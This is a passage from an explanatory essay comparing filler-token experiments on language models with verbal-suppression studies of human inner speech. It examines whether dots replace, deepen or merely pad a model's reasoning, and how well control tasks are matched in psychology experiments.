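Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots each, the swap raised the donor's answer from 96th place to 11th, a bigger change than we would expect if the dots were only padding. In 13% of cases the donor's answer reached first place, so the model gave the answer to a different question from the one it was asked.

The researchers got a similar result with the equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value from numbers in the prompt. In 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6%, so when the swap changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation rather than making the model solve the donor's problem.

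The most convincing test swapped only some of the dots. For sums of two atomic numbers, the researchers paired questions that shared the second element but not the first. Swapping all 53 filler positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Swapping only the 12 positions where the lens had most often found the first number raised it by 65 places, while swapping the other 41 raised it by 12. The positions where the lens most often found the number therefore had most of the effect on the answer, which would be unlikely if the lens were picking up by-products.

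Complete swaps were rare, perhaps because the model could still read the original question. In one middle layer, the position that produces the answer gave about 16% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, and the dots received 13–18%. The model therefore got much but not all of its information through the dots.

### Where the method falls short

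The lens can only express a hidden state in tokens from the vocabulary. It works for a number or a city, but could miss a half-formed plan or a set of probabilities. Brauer's team deliberately chose tasks whose intermediate results have names, and mostly studied compressed versions of two models. Outside researchers can't use the method on Claude or Gemini, which have shown some of the largest gains from filler tokens, because those models' hidden states are not public.

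Claude's behaviour provides indirect evidence. Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed this rule for 33.5% of the odd products when answering immediately and for 44.5% with filler. To follow the rule, the model has to determine whether the product is odd before writing any of it, but this requires only the last digits of the two numbers, not the whole product.

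Filler can also help without holding any information about the question. When Baherwani's team gave Qwen3-235B multiplications without worked examples, counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then prevented the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question. Accuracy was still 60.7%, even though those positions could not have held any intermediate results. This was a small gain on one task, but it means higher accuracy with filler doesn't by itself prove the model was working on the problem at the filler positions. To show that, researchers have to look for the intermediate results and test whether they affect the answer.

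### Does a hidden number count as a word?

One could reply that hidden states don't violate premise 1, because 7,000 numbers in a hidden state are not a word. If DeepSeek V3 can represent 77 without writing "77", it evidently doesn't need the word.

This is a good reply to the question of whether a model has to write its steps down. The dots remove the text, and a model that does equally well with them didn't need it. But researchers may also want to know whether the model needs the content of the steps, and replacing the text with dots can't settle that. A model that adds 77 and 35 at the dots may have gone through the same steps internally that it would have written out.

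The immediate-answer condition doesn't remove the content either. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate values from the equations at the position where the model produces its answer, even without filler. Subtracting the immediate-answer score from the score with written reasoning therefore compares a model that can write down its intermediate results with one that has to keep them all in its hidden states, not with one that has none.

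It's also debatable how different these hidden states are from words. The lens can only produce words, so finding words in the lists of decoded tokens is weak evidence that the states are verbal. The mixture of languages is more informative, because a state that yields the Chinese word for boron alongside English words is unlikely to be a silent English sentence. It seems closer to a concept the model could express in either language, though "Neptune" suggests it also has links to particular words.

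A similar question arises for people. Suppose someone repeating "the" selects the words "eighty-five" without simulating their pronunciation. On the abstraction view, this is inner speech and suppression has failed to block it, but on the motor simulation view it is not fully inner speech, so suppression has worked and the person has managed without inner speech. Researchers could therefore agree on everything that happened in the person's head and still disagree about whether premise 1 held.

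Whether the words were really kept out matters most when an experiment finds no loss in performance. Frank and colleagues found that a verbal load reduced counting accuracy by 14 points more than a spatial one. If some inner speech survived the verbal load, blocking all of it would probably have reduced accuracy further, so the result is still evidence that words helped. But when people find the right corner of a room while repeating speech, or a model answers correctly after dots in place of written reasoning, the content may have persisted in another form. Researchers can look for that content in an open model's hidden states, but with people they mostly have to rely on what participants report.

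## Is the rest of the computation left intact?

Premise 2 requires the replacement to remove only the words. A row of dots can give the model as many positions to work with as the written reasoning it replaces, but the model can then carry out only a much shorter chain of steps. People repeating "the" can still work step by step, but they lose a place to keep results between steps.

### Why dots add room but not depth

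Suppose a model with 60 layers is adding 48, 37 and 26. It reaches 85 at layer 40, and adding 26 would take another 30 layers. Only 20 are left, so it can't finish in one pass.

If the model writes "85", the next pass starts with that number at layer 1 and has all 60 layers for the second addition. If the model writes a dot instead, the dot's position can use the hidden state that holds 85 only from layer 41 upwards, because each layer can use only hidden states from lower layers. That leaves 20 layers for the second addition at every dot, however many dots there are.

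A layer-step is one layer's work at one position. In a 60-layer model, the longest chain in which each layer-step uses the result of the one before is 60 layer-steps, whether the model is given 0, 25 or 250 filler tokens. If the model instead writes 25 tokens of reasoning, it makes 26 passes in a row, one for each token and one for the answer, so the chain can approach 26 × 60 = 1,560 layer-steps.

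In practice the written chain falls short of 1,560 because each token carries little information. A token chosen from DeepSeek V3's vocabulary of about 129,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while each of the model's hidden states has about 7,000 numbers. Any information that doesn't fit in the token stays in the hidden states, where the lower layers can't access it.

Having the model write the dots itself makes no difference. The model then makes 26 passes in a row, but each one starts from a dot, regardless of what the previous pass computed. The same is true of counting, because 6 follows 5 whatever the question is.

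An immediate answer and an answer after filler allow equally long chains of serial steps, so the gain from filler comes from the extra positions. Written reasoning differs from an equally long row of filler in both content and serial depth. How much the difference in depth matters depends on how many serial steps the problem needs.

### Problems that split and problems that don't

In the 3SUM problem, you have to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The list −9, 4, 1, 6, 5 has ten possible triples, and ten people could check one each without talking to one another. One of them would find −9 + 4 + 5. Extra positions suit this problem because each triple can be checked independently.

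Now suppose each of 100 lockers contains a note with the number of another locker, and you have to say where you end up after following 64 notes. You don't know which locker to open third until you have read the note in the second, so helpers seem useless.

They can still help, though. If 100 people each take a different locker and work out where two notes lead from there, they can combine their answers to find where four notes lead, then eight, reaching 64 in 6 rounds. Each round still depends on the one before, but doubling the length of the trail adds only one round.

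Helpers can also save time by preparing for every possible result. If the next step depends on the last digit of a sum, ten people can each work out that step for one digit from 0 to 9 while someone else does the sum. Nine of their answers will go unused, but the right one is ready as soon as the digit is known. A model could use dots in the same way, using more positions so that it needs fewer layers.

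### A model trained to use dots

Pfau and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to use dots on a problem that splits into parts. They trained small models with 4 layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on a version of 3SUM in which each item is a short string of digits. The models had to decide whether any three items add up to zero in every digit place, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

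Half of the training examples included written reasoning that listed the sum of every pair. For instance, 75 and 22 give 97, and 13 is the matching third item. In the other half, dots replaced the reasoning. No pair's sum depends on any other, so each dot can add up one pair in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next layer. The position that gives the answer then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

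With dots, the model solved 100% of 12-item problems. Models trained to answer immediately got 66%, which was close to guessing, even though they made five times as many passes through the training data. Models could learn 6-item problems without dots. The longer problems evidently needed more room for computation, since 12 items make 66 pairs and 220 triples.

The researchers also checked that the model was using the dots to compute its answer. They took a model trained on 14 items with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. That fits the pairwise method they had in mind, because 14 items make 91 pairs, about half the number of dots.

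In a second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counted the pairs that add up to zero. Every digit in the list had been shifted by some amount, and the model saw the shifts only at the end of the list, so it couldn't do the work while reading. The best of five training runs scored 78.7% with an immediate answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written reasoning, so filler gave about 90% of the improvement that written reasoning did. The filler in this task repeated the shifted numbers, so it wasn't strictly meaningless, though it added no new information.

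The models learned to use filler only with special training. Models trained on dots but never on the written pair sums scored about 71% on the 14-item problems in all three runs, no better than with an immediate answer. Pfau and colleagues also trained models on more natural written reasoning that first found triples that worked in the first digit, then checked the next digit only for those. In eight of nine runs, this did not help the model use dots. In the ninth, the model scored over 95%, but it still got 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly needed them. Reasoning in which each step depends on the last doesn't teach a model to split the work between dots.

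Claude Opus 4.5 and several other recent models do better on arithmetic when given filler, without any training designed for it. Pfau and colleagues had expected adding whole numbers to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler.

The 3SUM result is unusually easy to interpret because the written pair sums didn't build on one another, so replacing them with dots removed no serial depth that the method needed. Premise 2 therefore holds here, and the trained model didn't need to read the sums.

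### What filler can do in theory

Theoretical work on filler tokens describes models as circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine some inputs into an output. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to answer, and its size is the number of gates. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The gates can count, for example by checking whether more than half of their inputs are on. Multiplying numbers and sorting lists are both in TC⁰.

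A single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, and adding dots doesn't change this as long as their number grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a slightly idealised transformer with enough dots can solve every problem in TC⁰. Their proof assigns each dot one combination of items to check. For a problem about triples from a list of *n* items, *n*³ dots cover every combination. To get beyond TC⁰, they had to repeat some of the model's layers, with more repetitions for longer inputs.

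London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that some models can solve strictly more problems with filler than without it. Their result applies to models that store each number with a fixed number of bits. In their construction, filler tokens represent a circuit's gates and wires, and two layers of the model compute one layer of the circuit. They also proved that filler can't make up for depth in general. For any number of layers, a deeper model can solve some problems that a model with that many layers can't, even with filler.

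In a small-scale test, a two-layer model given filler tokens learned to tell whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, but it apparently could not learn this without filler.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, unlike many proofs of this kind, these mostly don't depend on details of the idealised model. Once the model has filler and can tell its positions apart, what it can compute depends mainly on the number of layers and how precisely it stores numbers. The type of attention and the size of the hidden states make little difference.

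These theorems show that some setting of the model's weights could solve a problem, but training may never find that setting, as the failed 3SUM runs illustrate. The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they leave open what happens on questions of fixed size, such as one about the atomic numbers of two elements.

### A task that needs every step

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures what a model loses without its written reasoning. It uses a problem equivalent to working out which way a twenty-sided die ends up after a list of turns. The die can sit in 60 orientations, and the order of the turns matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough.

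They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. They prove that a model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling if you replace its reasoning with something that doesn't depend on what it wrote. If a standard conjecture is true, the ceiling for long lists of turns is practically the same as the accuracy of guessing, which is 1 in 60, or 1.67%.

Small models that wrote down the orientation after every turn got every list of up to 128 turns right. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

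The same models also fell to chance on an easier version of the task, which is like turning a dial with 60 positions, where the order of the turns doesn't matter. Other models, trained without written reasoning, solved the dial problem for 128 turns. So a fall to chance shows that these models relied on their text, but not that the task required text or serial depth.

Better evidence for the depth limit comes from models trained without written reasoning on the harder version. The researchers trained them to give the correct orientation after every turn, so the models had plenty of guidance. Models with 2 layers kept track of about 8 turns, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. They must have combined turns in parallel, because they tracked many more turns than they had layers. But at each depth, they lost track beyond a certain number of turns.

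The results for larger models are harder to interpret. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in full, it got 62% right with 4 turns and 29% with 8. With equally long filler or no reasoning, it never scored above 3%. Lack of depth can't explain its failure on 4 turns, since the small 4-layer models could track 30 turns. Qwen3-32B did equally badly on the dial problem without reasoning. Most likely it had never learned to follow such a list without writing.

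He and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of four models with filler on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points. They interpreted the remaining accuracy as the share of problems the models can solve without serial computation, but nobody knows the ceiling for this test. A model could also fail because it hasn't learned to do the work in one pass.

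### Which assumptions still stand

The ceiling for the die problem depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The die problem is in NC¹ because a circuit can combine the turns in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result remains. If the conjecture were false, circuits of some fixed depth could track any number of turns.

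Whether the conjecture still stands is worth checking, because some well-known assumptions about what computers can't do were disproved in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the claim that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this also refuted the strong version of the hypothesis. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. P versus NP remains open, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

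Neither result settles whether TC⁰ contains NC¹, because one concerns the time needed for a much harder problem and the other a different kind of circuit. He and colleagues list the question as open, so their result for the die problem is still conditional.

Most of the theory doesn't need the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal proved their description of what filler can do at fixed depth, and London and Kanade proved their separation. He et al. also have a version of their theorem that needs no conjecture, for models that store each number with a fixed number of bits. The hard task in that version is telling whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. London and Kanade's small model learned this task with filler, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the proof is about strings of unlimited length. The figures of 60 and 1,560 layer-steps don't depend on any conjecture either, because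 they follow from how a transformer is wired.

### Short chains fit inside the layers

Dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, which is possible even if they add no serial depth. Each step of those problems depends on the one before, but the earlier example had only four steps, and the model's roughly 60 layers may already provide enough depth for them.

Brauer and colleagues compared where the intermediate values appeared in 500 problems under three conditions: no filler, 25 dots and written reasoning. Without filler, the values all appeared at the position where the model gives its answer, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With dots, the layer order was the same, but the values were spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

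So with dots the model seems to do the same calculation as in an immediate answer, with more tokens to do it in. The chain of steps doesn't get longer, but the model may carry out each step more reliably or in fewer layers. The 30-point gain therefore doesn't conflict with the theory, and it doesn't show that dots can replace written steps in longer problems.

### Giving the dots a way to pass results on

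Measuring how much of filler's shortfall comes from missing depth would require restoring the depth while keeping the filler meaningless. Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, came close by changing the model. They added a second set of numbers to each position, which every layer can read and add to. After the last layer, the model passes these numbers to the first layer of the next position. A result from a high layer can then reach the first layer even if the token in between is filler.

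They added this to a version of Qwen3.5 with 4.2 billion parameters and 32 layers. The basic design adds only 2,752 parameters. With 25 filler tokens, the longest chain could in principle grow from 32 layer-steps to 26 × 32 = 832.

With ordinary fine-tuning, neither the changed model nor the standard one benefited from filler. The researchers therefore trained both on reasoning texts in which filler replaced 25% to 90% of each text. After this training, the two models did equally well when they answered immediately.

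With 1,024 filler tokens, the changed model gained 10 percentage points on average across six sets of problems, while the standard model lost about 2. On school maths problems (GSM8K), the changed model's score rose from 21% to 40%. The model gained nothing from 16 or fewer filler tokens, and most of the improvement came between 64 and 1,024.

When the researchers set the carried numbers to zero at the filler positions, the gain disappeared and the model's accuracy fell to just below that of an immediate answer. This is about what we'd expect if the filler had simply stopped being useful. A more general disruption of the model would probably have lowered accuracy further.

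This is the most direct evidence that premise 2 fails for standard models. Both models had the same filler and were trained on it in the same way, but only the one that could pass results on benefited. An experimenter who tested only the standard model would have found that filler gave about zero gain, and might have attributed the whole benefit of written reasoning to its words.

The experiment doesn't show how much of that benefit comes from depth alone. A standard model with ordinary fine-tuning scores above 90% on GSM8K when it can reason in writing, so the 19-point gain from 21% closes a bit more than a quarter of the gap. The rest may be due partly to the content of the written reasoning and partly to the model not having fully learned to use the filler. The carried numbers also hold far more information than a token, so the change gave the model extra memory as well as depth.

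There are other reasons for caution. The filler result comes from a single training run, using a variant of the design with 3.6% more parameters. On one of the six sets, which had only 40 problems, both models got worse with filler. Some layers of the "standard" model also keep a running memory of the text, so it isn't a pure transformer, though these layers don't pass results from higher layers back down to lower ones.

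### Time and memory in people

Someone repeating "the" can still work out that 48 + 37 = 85 and then use 85 in the next addition. The brain isn't limited to a fixed number of layers between one syllable and the next, and suppression doesn't stop a person from taking another step. In this respect, suppression leaves more of the computation intact than filler dots do.

But most experimenters don't control how much computation people do. A researcher running a filler-token experiment fixes the number of positions, whereas people in a task-switching experiment take as long as they need, and the experimenter measures that time.

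Suppose each addition takes 2 seconds, so 48 + 37 + 26 takes 4 seconds. Under suppression, a person forgets the first sum, 85, on half of the trials and spends another 2 seconds recomputing it. Their average time rises to 5 seconds, but they still get every answer right. With a 4-second deadline, they would get only half of the answers right. The same forgetting causes a 25% slowdown without the deadline and a 50-point loss of accuracy with it.

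In Baddeley and Hitch's early experiments, people reasoned more slowly but made hardly any more mistakes. Researchers who look only at accuracy may miss the extra work people did to maintain it. That extra work is harder to do when the experimenter sets the pace, as when Frank and colleagues flashed dots one at a time for people to count.

A more serious problem is that suppression also affects memory. Silently saying "eighty-five" puts the result into words and also keeps it available until the person needs it. Someone who can't use the phonological loop might do the first addition correctly and then forget the answer. Their accuracy would fall even if they hadn't used words to add, and a wordless store of the same size might have worked just as well.

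Suppression probably does much of its harm by interfering with memory, since it did little or no harm in the earlier experiments when people could see the signs or numbers they would otherwise have had to remember.

Foot tapping can't correct for this, because it doesn't take up a comparable store. A better control fills a different store to about the same degree, as Frank and colleagues did with matched loads of consonants and grid squares. Counting suffered more with the consonants, so students needed the verbal store in particular, though they may have needed it mainly to hold the count.

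The loss of memory breaks premise 2 if the experiment is meant to test whether people do the reasoning itself in words, because it is then a confound. If the experiment is meant to test whether inner speech helps people solve problems, the effect on memory belongs in the result, since aiding memory is one of the ways inner speech helps. An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing each intermediate result on the screen as soon as the person reaches it. If suppression still did more harm than tapping, the loss of memory would no longer be a good explanation.

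### How much of each loss is about content

Filler tokens leave a model's memory largely intact. At every dot, the model can still access the question and the hidden states from earlier positions, but it can't start again from the first layer with a result it has already computed. Suppressing inner speech has the opposite effect, because people can still take as many steps as they like but have a harder time remembering the results.

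Both experiments take away more than words, which tends to make words look more important than they are. This is less of a problem for null results. Pfau and colleagues' model did as well with dots as with written sums, even though it had less serial depth available. Similarly, if people do as well under suppression as they do when undisturbed, they have managed without one of their usual stores.

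When performance drops, the size of the confound depends on the task. It is small when the written steps don't build on one another, as in 3SUM, and when people can see everything they need. It may also be small when a model has learned to fit a short chain of steps into its layers. For long problems in which each step needs the one before, we can't separate the loss from filler into the effects of content and depth. In a standard transformer, a written token lengthens the chain only because it carries a result, so removing the content also removes the depth.

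## Does the replacement have effects of its own?

Talking makes arithmetic harder, and so does tapping a foot. Premise 3 allows for this, since it requires only that repeating a word be no more disruptive than the control task, apart from blocking inner speech. If the control task is a little too easy, an experiment can find a selective effect even when the main task doesn't depend on inner speech.

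Filler-token experiments usually have no control task. If a row of dots confuses a model, its worse performance can be mistaken for the effect of removing the reasoning's content, and if the dots help for some incidental reason, the improvement can be mistaken for hidden reasoning.

### Losing track of a false belief

In research on false beliefs, the results can depend heavily on the control. In a typical task, a character hides some food and leaves, someone else moves it, and the character returns. To predict where the character will look, people have to keep track of what the character believes as well as where the food is. Some theorists think this requires language, because a sentence like "she thinks it's under the first bucket" can be true even when the food is somewhere else.

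*Thinking While Talking* (Newton and de Villiers, 2007) tested this with videos of actors in animal costumes. Each of 81 women watched two videos, one in which a cat moved the food without the owner seeing and one in which the owner saw. After each video, two endings played side by side, and the women chose the one that made sense. During one video they repeated recorded speech as it played, and during the other they tapped out rhythms they had just heard. The researchers excluded 15 women who had not kept up the second task, which left 66.

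| Video | Correct while repeating speech | Correct while tapping rhythms |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 13 of 31 (42%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| True belief | 32 of 35 (91%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |

On the false-belief video, people who repeated speech scored 41 points lower than people who tapped, and did no better than guessing. On the true-belief video, the difference was only 9 points. Newton and de Villiers concluded that adults draw on language when they reason about false beliefs. They also argued that neither repeating speech nor tapping was too hard in itself, since nearly everyone got the true-belief video right.

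That argument is weaker than it looks, because the true-belief video is easier. Someone too distracted to keep track of the owner's belief will probably go by the food's real location, which gives the right answer when the belief is true and the wrong one when it is false. Distraction alone could therefore produce the same results.

### A slightly faster rhythm

Dungan and Saxe (2012), in *Matched False-Belief Performance During Verbal and Nonverbal Interference*, repeated the experiment with 72 students and two versions of the rhythm task. Tapping at 125 beats a minute made no detectable difference. At 150, students did worse than at 125 and about as badly as when they repeated speech, so the impairment was no longer specific to speech.

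This doesn't show which speed is fair. Researchers can make almost any control as disruptive as they like by making it harder, so a fast enough rhythm would match the effect of speech even if people needed words. To choose the speed, researchers need to compare the speech and rhythm tasks on something other than false beliefs.

Dungan and Saxe used a spatial memory test to match the difficulty of the two second tasks, repeating speech and tapping rhythms. Fourteen people watched squares light up one after another on a three-by-three grid, then clicked on them in the same order. With nothing else to do, they reproduced 5.9 squares on average. The researchers tried several versions of each second task and picked one of each that lowered this average by about the same amount. People managed 4.7 squares while repeating speech at 198 words a minute and 4.8 while tapping rhythms at 140 beats a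 minute.

Another 72 students then did these two tasks while watching cartoons in which a mouse hid cheese in one of three buckets and a cat moved it twice. The mouse saw both moves, only the first, or neither. Both tasks made the students less accurate, with no detectable difference between them. More than 80% of the wrong answers were the cheese's real location, so the students had lost track of what the mouse believed, or hadn't realised that it mattered, rather than just guessing.

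The result confirms that repeating speech makes people much worse at this task, but it provides no evidence that the missing words were responsible. Words could still have a small effect, because each student did only one trial with each second task, giving about 48 false-belief answers per task. If about half the answers were correct, the margin of error on the difference would be around 20 points. The study should have detected an effect of 41 points but could easily have missed one of 10.

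Researchers can also compare different main tasks, which avoids the need to match the second tasks. In *Belief attribution despite verbal interference* (2011), 58 adults watched silent cartoons about beliefs, goals or physical causes while repeating speech. Repeating speech lowered their performance overall, but no more for beliefs than for the other topics. The cartoons have to be equally difficult, which is also hard to guarantee, but this design has different weaknesses from the rhythm experiments and its result agrees with theirs.

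A verbal load may affect performance in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Eigsti and Irvine gave autistic and non-autistic adolescents a false-belief task with a verbal or a non-verbal load. The two groups were equally accurate, but under the verbal load the autistic adolescents were slower on false beliefs than on true ones.

### How to tell whether two tasks are equally hard

Newton and de Villiers also checked that their second tasks were equally demanding. In a pilot study, people judged whether all the cartoon faces in a group were oriented the same way. The participants were about as fast and accurate while repeating English speech as while tapping rhythms. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had made the same check with a visual search task for their blue wall experiment.

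Dungan and Saxe object that searching for a face doesn't require much memory or planning, so it might not reveal whether tapping and repeating speech use different amounts of these. Suppose, for example, that tapping takes 20% of a person's attention and repeating speech takes 50%. A search that needs 40% goes equally well with either, so the two tasks seem equally demanding. A false-belief task that needs 70% goes well during tapping but badly during speech, even if it doesn't depend on words.

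The grid task is a better test in this respect, because both second tasks clearly made it harder. But remembering a series of squares, tapping out a rhythm and following cheese from bucket to bucket all involve keeping a sequence in order. Perhaps tapping interfered with following the cheese, while speech interfered with putting the mouse's belief into words. If so, the two could harm performance equally for different reasons.

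In a task-switching experiment, researchers could use the pure lists to compare how distracting suppression and tapping are. If both slow plain addition equally, they are probably about equally distracting. But if neither slows it much, the pure lists are no more informative than the faces.

None of these checks can show that two tasks are equally hard in general, because one task may need more attention and the other more memory or more precise timing. The tasks also differ in more than difficulty. Newton and de Villiers first tried to have people copy a rhythm continuously, the way others repeated speech, but nobody could learn to do it. Instead, people listened to one bar and tapped it back during the next, whereas those repeating speech had to listen and talk at the same time.

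Matching the difficulty of the verbal and control tasks matters less when the hypothesis predicts a pattern that distraction alone would be unlikely to produce. Frank and colleagues found that people under a verbal load switched from counting to estimating, and Winawer and colleagues found that rehearsing digits slowed Russian speakers only when two blues had different names. A slightly harder control task probably wouldn't have produced either result. Newton and de Villiers predicted a larger loss on false beliefs than on true ones, but distraction would also be expected to produce that pattern.

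### Sorting cards

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test raises a similar question. People sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and learn only whether each choice was right. After a while the rule changes without warning, and they have to find the new one. They might well say "not colour, try shape" to themselves.

In 2005, Baldo and colleagues found that people with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, did poorly on this card-sorting test. That fits the idea that sorting depends on inner speech, but a stroke rarely damages language alone. Poor card sorting is also a classic sign of damage to the frontal lobes, which people need for planning and controlling attention. In 1995, Dunbar and Sussman used second tasks to imitate this kind of deficit in healthy people. Someone who sorts badly while repeating a word may therefore resemble a patient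 who has lost language or one who has trouble controlling attention.

To separate the two, researchers need to compare a second task that mainly occupies the phonological loop with one that mainly occupies the controller of attention. *An attempt to discriminate different types of executive functions* used this design with three new versions of the card test. The researchers also told people the exact sorting rule, so nobody could fail because they were too distracted to work it out. If people sorted worse only when the phonological loop was busy, that would support inner speech as the explanation much more strongly than an experiment with just one type of second task could.

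### "The", "Monday" and "ba-be-bi-bo-bu"

Researchers have to choose a kind of suppression before they can match a control task to it. In the 147 studies that De Livio and colleagues reviewed, people repeated syllables such as "la", nonsense strings such as "babataka", words such as "December" and numbers such as "753". In most of the studies, the researchers did not justify their choice by the effect they expected it to have.

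The choice of what to repeat probably matters. Speakers seem to store common syllables as ready-made movements, but have to assemble longer or less familiar words from smaller parts. A word like "Monday" may also call up its meaning, which "ta" can't do. However, De Livio and colleagues found no study that tested whether repeating a long word disrupts people more than repeating a short one. Some studies didn't report which language people spoke during suppression, or whether it was their native language, so it's hard to tell how practised the words were.

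People who repeat a syllable aloud also hear their own voice and can't help processing it, whereas people who mouth the syllable hear nothing. Foot tapping, the usual control, makes little noise, so it doesn't reproduce this part of suppression. If hearing a voice is itself distracting, speaking aloud will seem to block inner speech more effectively than it does.

Even a metronome adds a sound, which is harmless only if every group hears it, as in the experiment by Gaillard and colleagues.

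These differences mean that no single control suits every study. Tapping once a second may be a fair match for saying "the" once a second, but it is probably too easy to match saying "ba-be-bi-bo-bu" at twice the speed. An experiment that compared those two could produce an effect that looked selective but was due to the difference in effort.

### When filler stops a model from answering

The most obvious side effect of filler on a language model is that it stops answering in the required way. Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines and asked it to multiply four-digit numbers, with ten worked examples in the prompt. It scored 90.6% when it answered immediately. The table shows its accuracy with some of the 17 kinds of filler, each about 100 tokens long.

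| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers (1 1 2 3 5) | 92.1% |
| Dots | 92.0% |
| Counting in numerals (1 2 3) | 89.2% |
| Prime numbers | 80.6% |
| Alphabet | 74.3% |
| The word "pause" | 11.7% |
| Counting in words (one two three) | 0.8% |
| Animal names | 0.0% |

Counting in numerals lowered the score by about 1 point, while counting in words lowered it by 90. With the word-based filler, the model wrote long texts instead of short answers. Reading "one two three" can't have removed its ability to multiply. When the researchers mixed animal names into the Fibonacci numbers, making a quarter of the filler animal names was enough to produce outputs so long that the server timed out.

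An experimenter who had tried only animal names might have concluded that the model couldn't multiply at all without written reasoning. Reading the outputs would reveal the mistake, but less extreme cases are harder to spot. The model scored 10 points lower with prime numbers, and the score alone doesn't show whether it broke the format on some problems or made more errors.

Jang and colleagues found a similar problem with the padding token, which developers use to make texts the same length when a model processes several at once. The token carries almost no meaning, but inserting more than 64 of them sharply lowered accuracy in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Models normally learn to ignore padding, so a long row of it in the middle of a question may be especially unlike the text they were trained on.

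### Same length, different filler

Different fillers can also have different effects when the model answers properly. If filler helped only by adding positions, any two fillers with the same number of tokens should help equally.

Brauer and colleagues tested this by scrambling the filler. Ordered filler had raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by about 18 points on questions that required adding a number to a fact. With the same numbers or letters, and just as many of them, in random order, accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower, which erased more than half of the gain. The researchers concluded that the filler has to be a sequence that doesn't disrupt the model. A model that has just read "1 2 3" can easily predict the next token, and perhaps an unpredictable series uses some of the processing that would otherwise go to the question.

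The best filler also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the fillers that hurt accuracy most without worked examples tended to help most with ten, and vice versa. Counting raised accuracy by 3.6 points without examples but lowered it by 2.4 with ten, while random numbers lowered it without examples and raised it with ten.

The examples also made the choice of filler less important. With 100 filler tokens and no examples, the gains from the 17 kinds of filler had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. With ten examples, the standard deviation was 1.2 points, small enough for chance to affect the ranking. In five runs with random numbers as filler and ten examples, the gain ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 points. But chance should have shuffled the ranking rather than reversed it, so the reversal probably reflects a real effect.

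Animal names helped Qwen3-235B count variables in computer code much more than Fibonacci numbers did. The researchers also tested two mixtures, each with 50 tokens of animal names and 50 of Fibonacci numbers. With the animal names first, the model did nearly as well as with animal names alone. With the Fibonacci numbers first, it did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone. The beginning of the filler therefore mattered more than the end.

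To find where the difference arose, the researchers copied hidden states from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying them at any tested layer up to layer 30 closed over 90% of the performance gap, while copying them at layer 70 or later made performance slightly worse. So the filler's advantage arises early, before the model has finished processing the question, and the later layers build on it.

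They also trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the hidden states. At layer 75, the classifier was right 70% of the time with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler, compared with 20% for guessing. The model had apparently made more progress on the problem with the animal names than with the Fibonacci numbers, although both fillers gave it the same number of positions.

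No kind of filler is best for every model. Animal names helped Qwen3-235B count variables but reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 was less sensitive to the choice of filler, since almost all of the 17 kinds helped it and none made it worse. A researcher who tests just one kind can't tell how much of the result comes from the extra positions and how much from that particular text.

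### Gains without work on the question

Without worked examples, counting filler gave Qwen3-235B a small gain. The model kept nearly all of that gain when Baherwani and colleagues masked the earlier text so that the filler positions could not read the question. The probability it assigned to the correct answer also rose by as much with the mask as without it. This is the clearest evidence that filler can help for a reason other than extra computation on the question.

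The team repeated the test in a set-up where the model started with lower accuracy. Accuracy was 41.8% with no filler, 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with masked filler. With ten worked examples and random numbers as filler, the figures were 64.3%, 66.4% and 68.4%. The small advantage of masked filler may be due to chance, but the model did not need to work on the question at the filler positions to get its gain in any of these tests.

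The researchers suggest that the filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention, or that the answer's position in the text mattered.

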